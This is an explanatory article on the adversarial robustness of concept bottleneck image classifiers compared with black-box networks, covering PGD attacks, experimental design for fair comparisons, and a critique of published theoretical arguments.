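# Are concept bottleneck models more or less vulnerable to adversarial perturbations than black-box networks of the same shape?

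## Concept bottlenecks and adversarial perturbations

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first scores a short list of human-named concepts, then computes its answer from those scores alone. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, it scores concepts such as "black wings" or "hooked beak" and uses the scores to predict the species. People call most other neural networks black boxes because nobody has assigned meanings to their intermediate features. Both kinds can fail under an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to alter the output. Researchers disagree about whether named concepts make a network easier or harder to fool.

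Around 2009, computer vision researchers recognised faces and animals by first predicting their attributes, until networks that went straight from pixels to answer became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks and gave it its present form. These models are attractive because a person can read the concept scores, correct a wrong one and see the answer change.

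### From a photograph to a species

The bird model that Koh and colleagues built takes a photograph cropped and resized to 299 by 299 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers in total. Its encoder, g, turns these numbers into 112 concept scores. The encoder is Inception-v3, an image network already trained on a large general collection of photographs, which Koh and colleagues trained further on birds. Each score is a logit, a real number that is positive when the network rates the concept as more likely present than absent. For a photograph of a crow, the score for black wings should be high and the score for red wings low.

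The head, written h, receives those 112 numbers and nothing else. Here it is a single linear layer: for each of 200 species it multiplies every concept score by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and the species with the largest total becomes the prediction. The whole model is

$$f(x) = h(g(x)),$$

where x is the photograph. Notation varies between papers. Koh and colleagues write f for the head, while Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, use h as above.

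Some designs add a direct connection from the pixels to the species to make up for concepts missing from the list. A perturbation could then change the predicted species without passing through any concept, and such a network falls outside the definition used here.

Almost any classifier can become a CBM. Koh and colleagues resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and add a training loss that pushes each unit to match its own concept label. For the bird photographs, they gave Inception-v3 an output layer of 112 units and put the linear head after it. The narrow layer by itself barely reduced ordinary accuracy. A network trained only on species labels misclassified 17.5% of test photographs with the layer and 17.3% without it.

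### Training the encoder and the head

Each training photograph $x_i$ has a label $c_{ij}$ for each concept $j$ and a class label $y_i$. The loss $L_C$ measures the error on a concept, and $L_Y$ measures the error on the class. The training schedules differ in which loss can update which part of the network.

Sequential training fits the encoder first and the head second:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_i \sum_j L_C(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}), \qquad \hat h = \arg\min_h \sum_i L_Y(h(\hat g(x_i)), y_i).$$

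The encoder is complete before the head exists, so the class loss never touches it. Joint training fits both at once on a weighted sum:

$$\hat g, \hat h = \arg\min_{g,h} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y(h(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda \sum_j L_C(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}) \Big].$$

λ sets how much a concept error counts relative to a class error; Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for the birds. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. At λ = 0 the concept term disappears, leaving a black-box network with the same layers as a CBM but trained only on class labels, here called the unlabelled twin. Koh and colleagues trained one as their control and called it the standard model. Its error on the bird photographs was 17.5%, against 19.9% for the joint CBM and 24.3% for the sequential one, so before any attack the twin's error is almost seven points lower than the sequential model's.

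Post-hoc training begins with a network that somebody has already trained for another purpose. Its features φ(x) stay frozen, and only a new layer a, often a linear one, learns to read the concepts off them:

$$\hat a = \arg\min_a \sum_i \sum_j L_C(a_j(\phi(x_i)), c_{ij}), \qquad g(x) = \hat a(\phi(x)).$$

The head then learns from g as in sequential training. This is the basic version. Published methods vary the concept loss and the source of the labels, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists several. Because φ stays fixed, its features respond to a perturbation exactly as they did before anyone chose the concepts. Those features may also predict the concepts poorly. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear readouts to their standard bird network, the average concept error was 9.3%, against 3.4% for an encoder trained on the concepts from the start.

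The 2020 method requires hand-made labels for every concept, which few datasets have. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes newer models that either take concept labels from a pretrained vision-language model (a network that relates images to text) or discover concepts in the data without labels. The head has changed less and is still typically linear or sparse. Knab and colleagues also stress that the design works only as well as its list of concepts. If the list omits something that matters for the class, the model either loses accuracy or encodes the missing information in the scores of the listed concepts. A result about CBMs with hand-labelled concepts and a fully trained encoder therefore need not apply to a model with machine-made labels and a frozen encoder.

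### Perturbations, norms and budgets

An attacker adds a change δ to the input x. The attack on the class succeeds if f(x + δ) gives a wrong class and the size of δ is no more than a budget ε. Two norms are common for measuring this size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, however many numbers change. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

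L-infinity and L2 budgets permit quite different changes. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 0.001 lets the attacker shift each of the crow photograph's 268,203 values by 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. That change has an L2 length of about 0.52. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.52 could instead move a single colour value across about half its range.

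A perturbation budget also means little unless the pixel scale is given. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) state L-infinity budgets of 0.2 for bird photographs and 30 for handwritten digits in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*. Their algorithm clamps pixels to the range from 0 to 1, where a change of 30 is impossible, so the budget of 30 presumably refers to a scale from 0 to 255.

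### Projected gradient descent

Most of the comparisons use one attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made standard with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights to reduce the loss. PGD instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss increases. Under an L-infinity budget, the steps are as follows.

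1. Start from the original image x, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, and keep only its sign.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction of that sign.
4. Project: return any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the edge of the allowed range, and keep all values valid as colours.
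5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In one line,

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}), y))\big),$$

where S is the set of perturbations within the budget and Π is the projection. Take a colour value of 0.500, a budget of 0.003 and a step of 0.001. If the sign stays positive, three rounds bring the value to 0.503. A fourth would make it 0.504, and the projection puts it back to 0.503. The other values can go on changing meanwhile, and this one can turn back if its sign flips. For an L2 budget the attacker usually scales the gradient to a fixed length in place of taking signs, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε whenever it grows too long.

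Step size and the number of steps matter as much as the budget. Sinha and colleagues use the same signed steps but stop when they reach the budget, with no projection or further search at its edge. For the attack that erases a concept, they allow 1,000 steps of 0.0001, which can move a pixel by at most 0.1, so on the bird images the attack could not reach the stated budget of 0.2.

To attack a CBM, PGD backpropagates the class loss through the head and then the encoder. The attacker changes only the pixels, which shifts the 112 concept scores. Replacing the class loss with the concept loss produces a concept-level attack, which aims to change the predicted concepts whether or not the predicted species changes.

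All this requires the weights, and an attack by someone who has them is a white-box attack. Security researchers call an attack "black-box" when the attacker lacks the weights, whereas interpretability researchers call a network a black box when nobody can say what its features mean. The two meanings are unrelated, so Rasheed and colleagues are consistent when they criticize the "black-box" nature of deep networks and then run white-box attacks on them. Here "black-box" always describes the network, not what the attacker knows.

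### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. With a budget of zero, it equals ordinary accuracy. Inputs that the model misclassifies without any attack also count as errors. Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model. PGD may fail to find a harmful perturbation that exists, so the measured value is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack with the same budget.

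The most common way to raise it is adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed inputs. Formally, the training looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big].$$

The inner maximization finds the worst perturbation of each training image. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) describes PGD as the most widely used way to approximate it. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the images that PGD returns. This needs justification because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* uses Danskin's theorem to show that, if the loss is continuously differentiable, the gradient at the true inner maximum gives a valid descent direction, though PGD only approximates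 that maximum.

Adversarial training methods differ in ways that matter when comparing CBMs with black-box networks. Rasheed and colleagues train on a weighted mixture of clean and perturbed images. For a CBM, the perturbations can be chosen to raise either the class loss or the concept loss. Sinha and colleagues raise the concept loss, which is impossible for a network without concept labels.

### The birds and the digits

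One of the two datasets that recur in this literature is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, around 59 per species. Crowdworkers who were not bird experts marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes. Their answers were noisy, since one might call a belly red and another reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data were marked as having black wings, all crows were given that label. They then dropped every attribute present in fewer than 10 species, which left 112 concepts. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same concept labels, even if the wing is out of sight. The labels describe which species resemble each other and how, but they contain no information about an individual photograph beyond its species.

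Concept MNIST is a set of handwritten digits labeled with concepts. The version used by Sinha and colleagues has 12 concepts. Ten encode which digit it is ("is a 4", "is a 5"), and the other two record whether the digit, as printed in a standard typeface, has a curved line and whether it has a straight one. For example, a 6 has only a curved line, a 7 has only a straight line, and a 5 has both. Since ten of the concepts identify the digit, the head has to compute very little, which makes this a weak test of how a real bottleneck affects a network. Rasheed and colleagues start from the same concepts but add others in one experiment, such as closed loops and points where lines cross, so "Concept MNIST" does not always refer to the same set of labels.

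### Two opposed expectations

Rasheed and colleagues expected training on concepts to improve robustness, because the encoder would filter out image variation that is irrelevant to the class and so weaken perturbations made of such variation before they reach the head. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, expects it to increase vulnerability, because a few hundred named scores give an attacker a small, readable target that an ordinary network lacks. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, also note that an attacker can target a CBM's concepts as well as its class. The two expectations are partly compatible, because training on concepts could make the species prediction more robust and still leave the concept scores easy to change.

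## Designing a comparison that separates architecture from training

Turning an ordinary image classifier into a CBM means adding a narrow layer and training with concept labels. Either change could make the network easier or harder to fool. A researcher can make either one without the other, so there are four networks to compare.

| | Class labels only | Class and concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| No narrow layer | Ordinary network | Side-task network |
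| Narrow layer | Unlabelled twin | CBM |

The side-task network predicts the species directly from its last wide layer of features, and a separate output predicts the concepts from the same features. The concept loss therefore shapes the features, but the species prediction does not depend on the concept scores. Researchers usually call this multitask learning.

### Two effects and their interaction

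Let R be a network's robust accuracy under a given attack and budget. The architecture effect is what the narrow layer adds when the labels stay the same, and the supervision effect is what the concept labels add when the layers stay the same. Each has two versions, because the grid has two rows and two columns:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{architecture effect, class labels only} &= R_{\text{twin}} - R_{\text{ordinary}}\\
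\text{architecture effect, with concept labels} &= R_{\text{CBM}} - R_{\text{side}}\\
\text{supervision effect, no narrow layer} &= R_{\text{side}} - R_{\text{ordinary}}\\
\text{supervision effect, narrow layer} &= R_{\text{CBM}} - R_{\text{twin}}
\end{aligned}$$

If the narrow layer helps equally with and without concept labels, the two architecture effects are equal. The interaction is the amount by which they differ:

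$$\text{interaction} = R_{\text{CBM}} - R_{\text{side}} - R_{\text{twin}} + R_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

A CBM and its unlabelled twin have the same layers, so a difference between them can come only from the training objective. This is the comparison that Rasheed and colleagues ran in 2024, and it cannot reveal what the narrow layer does, because both networks have one. Comparing a CBM with an ordinary network mixes the two changes:

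$$R_{\text{CBM}} - R_{\text{ordinary}} = (R_{\text{twin}} - R_{\text{ordinary}}) + (R_{\text{CBM}} - R_{\text{twin}}).$$

The invented robust accuracies below show how much the mixture can hide. In every row the CBM beats the ordinary network by six points.

| Invented case | Ordinary | Twin | Side-task | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the narrow layer matters | 30% | 36% | 30% | 36% |
| Only the concept labels matter | 30% | 30% | 36% | 36% |
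| Only the combination matters | 30% | 30% | 30% | 36% |

Each row leads to different practical advice. A builder could skip the expensive concept labels if the top row holds, or the bottleneck if the middle row holds. Testing the twin as well shows whether the top row holds, but distinguishing between the other two rows requires the side-task network.

Koh and colleagues trained all four kinds of network on the bird photographs, but they measured ordinary accuracy and ran no attacks. Their results, converted here from error rates, illustrate the grid with real networks. The ranges are two standard deviations over random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set a network's starting weights and the order of its training images.

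| | Class labels only | Class and concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| No narrow layer | 82.7% ± 0.3 | 83.8% ± 0.2 |
| Narrow layer | 82.5% ± 0.8 | 80.1% ± 0.6 (joint CBM) |

Koh and colleagues call the network in the top right cell a typical multitask setup, which normally means no narrow layer. On that reading, concept labels raised accuracy by 1.1 points in a network without a bottleneck and lowered it by 2.4 points in a network with one. The interaction is −3.5 points, with a range of about ±1.1 if the four cells vary independently. So the effect of concept labels on accuracy changes sign here depending on whether the network has a bottleneck, and their effect on robustness may depend on it too.

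The narrow layer alone made almost no difference. One reason to expect this is that the linear head receives the raw logits, so the last two layers are equivalent to multiplying the features by a single matrix. The only restriction is that this matrix's rank cannot exceed 112, whereas an ordinary final layer for 200 species can have rank 200. A much narrower layer would restrict the network more, and the argument would not hold if a nonlinear function followed the layer.

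The concept-label column also covers more than one treatment. A joint CBM differs from its twin only by the added concept loss, while a sequential CBM's encoder gains the concept loss and also no longer receives the class loss. If the concept loss causes a difference in robustness between a joint CBM and its twin, that difference should shrink as the concept weight λ falls towards zero. Any difference that remains at a negligible λ must come from something else in the training.

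### Transformers against convolutional networks

The grid separates architecture from training only if the four networks are alike in every other respect. Computer vision researchers learned how much this matters when they compared transformers with convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, while a transformer divides the image into patches and relates every patch to every other through self-attention. Around 2021, several papers reported that transformers were much harder to fool than convolutional networks.

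Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that these comparisons were unfair. Researchers had typically compared a convolutional network of about 25 million parameters with a transformer of about 86 million. They also trained the two on different data, for different numbers of epochs (passes through the training set), and with different data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters, with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million. After 100 epochs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the two reached 76.9% and 76.8% clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack).

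They then ran AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks. At a budget of 0.001 the transformer was still ahead, with 22.1% robust accuracy against 17.8%. At 4/255, a more usual budget, both fell to zero. Adversarial training brought the robust accuracy at 4/255 up to 35.50% for the transformer and 26.41% for the convolutional network, which looks like a clear win for transformers. But the two also used different activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions that follow most layers. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and has a kink there, while DeiT-S uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Once Bai and colleagues put GELU into ResNet-50 and repeated the adversarial training, it reached 35.51%. The nine-point lead was gone. (They give single figures without a spread over seeds, so agreement to the second decimal is partly luck.)

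A second advantage of the transformer disappeared in much the same way. In one attack, the attacker pastes textured patches over as much as a tenth of the image, a far more visible change than the perturbations discussed so far. Without adversarial training, the transformer kept 47.7% accuracy under this attack and the convolutional network, ResNet-50, kept 19.7%, even though their clean accuracies were almost equal. But the transformer's training had included CutMix, an augmentation similar to the attack that pastes a piece of one training image into another. With CutMix and a set of random distortions added to its training, ResNet-50 reached 52.4%.

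Training both networks with the same recipe did not work. The strong augmentation used for DeiT-S made adversarial training of ResNet-50 unstable, and the DeiT-S optimizer made it collapse. DeiT-S did train with the ResNet-50 recipe, but its robust accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack was 31.9%, against 40.3% with a recipe suited to it. Using the same settings for both would therefore have put one network at a disadvantage, and the choice of settings would have determined which one. Bai and colleagues treat swapping an activation function as a change to the recipe, but it could arguably be a change to the architecture.

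The transformer kept one advantage after the matching. On images unlike the training data, such as corrupted or stylised photographs, it still outperformed the best ResNet-50 that Bai and colleagues could train, and they credited self-attention. A year later, in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) contested this. They built convolutional networks without attention that matched or beat transformers on such images, by cutting the input into patches, enlarging the filters and removing some activation and normalization layers. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) also found that recent convolutional networks could be as reliable as transformers, and saw "no clear winner".

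Later work on adversarial robustness has mostly agreed with the matched result. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) cites evidence that convolutional networks and transformers are comparably robust under identical conditions, and the review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) traces the early claims to unfair comparisons. Small design choices can matter as much as the family. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutions significantly affected robustness. With that change, a convolutional network was the most robust under the L-infinity budget used in training, and a transformer was the most robust to L1 and L2 attacks, which it had not trained on. New training methods can also change which family is more robust. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training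 for Vision Transformers* (2026) mentions a 2024 method that makes transformers more robust than convolutional networks.

A CBM and a black-box network are easier to match than a transformer and a convolutional network because they are more alike. But the nine-point gap that disappeared when the activation function changed is about as large as many differences that papers would present as findings about architecture.

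### What else must match

Pretraining alone can make one network more robust than another. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) tested 326 publicly available image networks and found that training on a larger dataset improved most of the qualities measured but lowered the adversarial robustness of transformers. Many newer CBMs start from a vision-language model, so if one is compared with a black-box network pretrained only on ImageNet, any difference may come from the pretraining. It also matters which layers are trained after pretraining. In the same study, self-supervised networks (pretrained without labels) were less robust to attack than ordinary supervised ones when only the final layer was then trained, whereas training the whole network afterwards improved most qualities. A post-hoc CBM on a frozen network therefore needs to be compared with a black-box model that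 keeps the same network frozen, as in the post-hoc comparison in *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

Even a perfectly matched pair tests only one starting network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports on 40 pretrained networks, each adapted with two adversarial losses and three fine-tuning procedures on six datasets. Adversarially pretrained networks did best when there was little computing power for fine-tuning, but networks with ordinary supervised pretraining did better when there was more. A result for CBMs built on one pretrained network could similarly reverse on another.

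Data augmentation needs to match for the reason illustrated by CutMix, but CBMs add a complication. Koh and colleagues randomly crop the training photographs and shift their colours. A crow's species label stays correct after these changes, but its "black wings" label may not, because the crop may have removed the wings or the colour shift may have changed their colour. Augmentation can therefore add noise to the concept labels but not to the class labels. A careful study would repeat the comparison without the colour shifts.

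The two networks also need heads of equal capacity, which is easy to overlook because the head is small. For the digits, Rasheed and colleagues use a head with a hidden layer of 32 units. If the ordinary network went straight from its features to the ten digits, it would lack that layer as well as the bottleneck, and any difference between the two could come from the extra depth. Similar clean accuracy does not show that two heads are equivalent. When Koh and colleagues replaced a three-layer head with a linear one for grading arthritis from knee X-rays, accuracy on both grades and concepts stayed about the same, but correcting wrong concept scores by hand helped the model less. The two heads thus responded differently to altered concept scores, which an attacker also produces.

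The activation at the bottleneck affects both accuracy and the attack. When Koh and colleagues used a sigmoid to turn each concept score into a probability before the head, the joint model's error on the birds rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. A sigmoid is also almost flat for confident scores. Its slope falls from 0.25 at a logit of 0 to about 0.000045 at a logit of 10, so the gradient that PGD sends back through a very confident concept shrinks by a factor of more than 5,000. PGD takes the sign of the gradient, which partly protects it, but gradients this small can round to zero or be outweighed by those from a few unsure concepts. The model would then look robust because the attack had failed. A CBM with a sigmoid should have a twin with a sigmoid, though the two may still saturate to different degrees.

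The training schedule includes the number of epochs, the optimizer, the learning rate and the rule for choosing the final version of the network. Koh and colleagues searched separately for good settings for each bird model, so the four cells may have ended with different learning rates and amounts of regularization. They also picked the sequential encoder by its concept accuracy and the other models by their class accuracy. These choices are sensible for a study of clean accuracy, but in a study of robustness they leave it unclear whether a gap comes from the concept labels or from another difference, such as a stronger penalty on large weights. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* criticizes earlier benchmarks for forcing one set of settings on every model, and the collapsed training runs of Bai and colleagues support the criticism. The fairest option seems to be an equal search for every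 cell, with the same range of settings, number of trials and rule for picking the winner. The researcher can then report the shared-settings result alongside it.

A gap between models is only worth discussing if it is large compared with the variation between random seeds. If accuracy in each cell has a standard deviation of s across training runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4s, and the interaction, which combines four runs, has one of 2s. Averaging over several seeds reduces both. The choice of test images adds a standard error of about 3.5 points with 200 images and a robust accuracy near 40%. Attacking the same images in every model removes part of this error, but testing one trained network on many sets of images doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ.

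Clean accuracy is the hardest of these to match, because concept training often lowers it, as it did for the bird CBMs. Researchers can adjust the networks until they are equally accurate, for example by enlarging the weaker one, but then their sizes differ. They can also test only inputs that both models classify correctly, or leave the accuracies unequal and choose a measure that accounts for the difference.

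### Robust accuracy or relative loss

Take an invented pair of models. An attack takes model A from 80% accuracy to 40%, and model B from 70% to 38%. A has the higher robust accuracy, by two points. But A has lost half of its correct answers, while B has lost 32 of 70, or about 46%. This share is the relative loss:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

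Published studies use both kinds of measure. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports plain accuracy under attack, which it describes as standard in the field. Hesse and colleagues divide accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, so that a network does not appear more robust merely because its clean accuracy is higher. A is more robust than B by the plain measure but less robust by the relative one.

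A is the better model to deploy. If an attacker perturbs a fraction p of the inputs, A's overall accuracy is 80 − 40p percent and B's is 70 − 32p percent. A therefore leads by 10 − 8p points, which is positive even when every input is attacked. Relative loss is a better measure of how easily an attacker can overturn a correct answer, which is closer to what people mean when they ask whether concepts make a network harder to fool.

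However, relative loss can make a classifier look more robust than it is. An attack cannot change the output of a classifier that gives the same answer for every photograph, so its relative loss is zero, even though with 200 equally common species it is right only 0.5% of the time. Relative loss can also mislead in less extreme cases. Suppose that A and B both classify the same 70 photographs out of 100 correctly, and A also classifies ten harder ones correctly. Under attack, A still gets 40 of the shared 70 right and B gets 38, but A gets all ten harder ones wrong. A therefore loses 50% of its correct answers and B loses 46%, although A was harder to fool on the photographs that both could classify. Without the results for individual images, a reader cannot tell this case from one in which B really is more stable.

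Testing only on inputs that both models classify correctly avoids the problem but narrows the conclusion, since these tend to be the easier photographs. A sound report of a CBM experiment would therefore give clean accuracy, robust accuracy, relative loss and the result on these shared inputs, all at several perturbation budgets. At very small budgets, clean accuracy determines the ranking, and at large ones every undefended model may have zero robust accuracy, as both of Bai and colleagues' networks did. Between those extremes, the ranking can change with the budget, so a result at a single budget can favor either model.

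### A checklist for published comparisons

- Which of the four networks did the researchers train? A CBM and its twin can support a claim about the training objective, but not one about the narrow layer.
- Did the networks start from the same pretrained weights, and did the same layers go on learning?
- Do the augmentation, the head and the activation at the bottleneck match?
- Did every network get an equal search for good settings, with the same rule for choosing the final version?
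- Does the ranking hold for robust accuracy, for relative loss and on the inputs that all the models classify correctly?
- Is the gap larger than the spread over several training runs?
- Was the attack strong enough against each model, including any with a sigmoid at the bottleneck?

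## Why the filtering argument does not settle the matter

Rasheed and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for their expectation that concepts filter out perturbations, one about gradients and one about information. Both are intuitive, but neither is a proof.

### The gradient argument

Rasheed and colleagues define a network's vulnerability as the size of the gradient of its output with respect to its input:

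$$V = \|\nabla_x f(x)\|.$$

They want to show that V is smaller with a concept bottleneck than without one. For a CBM, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x h(g(x)) = \nabla_x g(x)\,\nabla_c h(c), \qquad c = g(x).$$

The rest of their argument is informal. The encoder captures only relevant concepts, so they expect it to pass on less of any perturbation. The head receives only this compressed version, so they expect it to react less too, and they conclude that the product is smaller.

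The chain rule splits the gradient into two factors but puts no limit on either. It splits the gradient of the unlabelled twin in the same way, because the twin is also h(g(x)). Only the concept loss could make V differ between the two models, and the derivation never uses that loss, so the inequality is an assumption.

The concept loss could even make the model more vulnerable. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no concepts, keeps falling as a correct logit grows, from about 0.127 at a logit of 2 to 0.018 at a logit of 4. Training on concepts therefore rewards large logits, and the easiest way to get them is often a steeper encoder, whose logits change more for the same change in input.

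Even a proof that V is smaller would not settle which model is more vulnerable. Halving every weight and constant in the last linear layer of any network halves all the class scores, and therefore V. But the same species still gets the highest score on every photograph, and every perturbation that fooled the original network still works.

What matters is the gradient relative to the margin, which is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. In a linear model, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε does best by shifting every input by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the margin m by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the largest safe budget is

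$$r = \frac{m(x)}{\sum_i |w_i|},$$

where w is the gradient of the margin. Halving all the scores halves the top and the bottom, and r stays the same. For an L2 budget, the denominator is the straight-line length of w instead. DeepFool, one of the attacks that Rasheed and colleagues run, uses this L2 ratio to estimate how far an input is from the decision boundary. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so the ratio is only a local estimate, but it at least measures the right thing.

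### One strong input and ten weak ones

A hypothetical linear classifier shows how a model's confidence can fail to match its robustness. It distinguishes crows from gulls using eleven numbers. For the average crow, one strong input has the value 1 and ten weak inputs have the value 0.1 each. For the average gull, the signs are reversed. The classifier adds up the weighted inputs and outputs "crow" if the total is positive.

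| | Weight 1 on the strong input only | Weight 1 on all eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the average crow | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 11 |
| Safe L-infinity radius | 1 | 2/11, or about 0.18 |

Using all eleven inputs doubles the score but makes the classifier more than five times as easy to fool. Each weak input adds only 0.1 to the score, but an attacker can shift the score as much by perturbing a weak input as by perturbing the strong one.

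Ordinary training would still use the weak inputs, because they improve accuracy. Suppose individual birds vary around the average, with independent normal noise of variance 1 on the strong input and 0.1 on each weak one. The most accurate classifier then gives all eleven inputs equal weight. The two compare as follows under attack.

| L-infinity budget | Strong input only | All eleven |
|---|---|---|
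| 0 | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.05 | 82.9% | 84.7% |
| 0.1 | 81.6% | 73.8% |
| 0.2 | 78.8% | 44.4% |

The ranking reverses at a perturbation budget of about 0.06. Rasheed and colleagues found a similar reversal between the twin and the sequential CBM on the bird photographs, but a reversal alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

If we add labels for a concept that depends on the strong input alone, the concept loss moves weight onto that input, and the classifier becomes more robust and less accurate. But some concepts may be visible only in the weak inputs. To predict one of those, the encoder has to add up all ten weak inputs, which gives a score of 1, a total weight of 10 and a safe radius of just 0.1.

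A CBM could have both concepts and a head that adds their two scores. It would then compute the same total as the fragile classifier and have the same radius of 0.18. Compressing eleven numbers into two scores with human-readable names would not make the attack any harder.

### What compression discards

The information argument, which uses entropy, is that squeezing a photograph into a few concepts discards the details that an attacker exploits. Let X be the photograph, C the concept scores and Y the class, and let H(Y|X) be the uncertainty about the class that remains once the photograph is known. Rasheed and colleagues measure the effect of the bottleneck by

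$$\Delta I = H(Y \mid X, C) - H(Y \mid X).$$

But C is a function of X, as they state. Anyone who has the photograph can run the encoder to get the scores, so the scores add no information beyond what the photograph contains. The two entropies are therefore equal, and ΔI is zero for any encoder, whether it belongs to a CBM or its twin.

Rasheed and colleagues come close to noticing this. They prove that ΔI cannot be positive and observe that it is zero when C adds nothing to X, but they take zero to mean that C perfectly captures whatever in the photograph is relevant to the class. A broken encoder that gives every photograph the same scores would also produce a zero. Sinha and Zhang repeat the term in their survey as a possible proxy for how vulnerable a CBM is, but it cannot rank models because it is always zero.

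They also describe a CBM as a Markov chain from X to C to Y, which means that once the concepts are known, the photograph adds no information about the class. This holds by construction for the model's own prediction, and equally for the twin's. It holds for the real species only if the concept list is complete.

One could repair the argument by using H(Y|C) − H(Y|X), the information about the class that the bottleneck really loses. This can be greater than zero, but it measures a cost in accuracy. Entropies are also averages over natural photographs, whereas an attacker deliberately makes unnatural ones. A compressed representation can therefore be efficient on every ordinary image and still be easy to push around, like the two scores in the linear example. (Networks trained with an explicit penalty on information are a separate case.)

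More fundamentally, the filtering argument conflicts with the research it draws on. Rasheed and colleagues say that concepts remove "irrelevant" features, meaning those that contribute little to predicting the class, and they identify these with the non-robust features that attackers exploit. But the research they cite for the term "non-robust" found that such features can predict the class well.

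### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attackers exploit patterns that are highly relevant to the class. They call any function f from images to numbers a feature. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

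$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. In the linear example, the sum of the ten weak inputs is such a feature at any perturbation budget above 0.1, while the strong input stays robust up to a budget of 1.

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set of adversarial images. They took pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, perturbed each one until an ordinary network classified it as some other class, and labelled it with that class. A picture that anyone would call a dog might be labelled "cat", and the only evidence for "cat" was a perturbation too small to notice.

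A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In a stricter version, the pictures in each class were all altered towards the same other class and given its label, so a network that relied on what a person could see would learn the wrong answers. The new network still got 43.7% right. The imperceptible patterns must therefore carry information about the class, and a filter that keeps whatever is relevant would keep them.

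A companion experiment is more encouraging for CBMs. Ilyas and colleagues made another version of the training set that contained, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good robust accuracy. So a network can become robust by learning from the right features, without training on attacks. But they needed an adversarially trained network to pick out those features. Concept labels don't change the photographs, so the fragile patterns stay in the training data.

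Predicting a human-named concept such as "black wings" is just another classification task, and the encoder will use any pattern that helps. The concept predictor isn't necessarily robust just because people are. Invisible perturbations don't change people's judgments of a crow's wing color or its species, yet networks trained on species labels are easy to fool. A better question, which comes from replacing y with a concept label in the two definitions, is whether the features that best predict the concept are more robust than those that best predict the species. The answer could easily differ from one concept to the next.

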